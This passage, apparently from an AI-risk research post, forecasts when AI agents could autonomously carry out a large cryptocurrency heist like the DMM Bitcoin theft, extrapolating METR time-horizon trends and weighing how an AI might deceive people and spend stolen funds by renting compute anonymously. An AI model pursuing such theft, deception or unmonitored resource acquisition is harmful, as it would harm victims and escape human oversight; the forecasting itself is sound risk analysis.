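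METR's trend gives a rough idea of when agents might be able to do as much work as a heist requires. The earlier estimate for the DMM Bitcoin heist was 90 person-weeks. Starting from one week in September 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the 50% horizon would reach 90 weeks around September 2028. The 80% horizon would reach it in about May 2029.

Those dates could be too late, because much of a heist divides into separate jobs. If the longest job that one person has to do from start to finish takes eight weeks, the 50% horizon would reach it in August 2027. Errors in the measured horizons matter less than the choice of job length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the dates by about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of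 that analysis.

The dates could also be too early, because METR's trend comes mainly from well-specified technical work. Nobody has established a comparable trend for deceiving people or judging when to act. A superhuman AI researcher would presumably be better at both than current agents, and would probably find live video calls much easier. It still couldn't hold a bank account in its own name, so its ability to spend the money alone would depend on how many sellers would rent computers to an anonymous customer.
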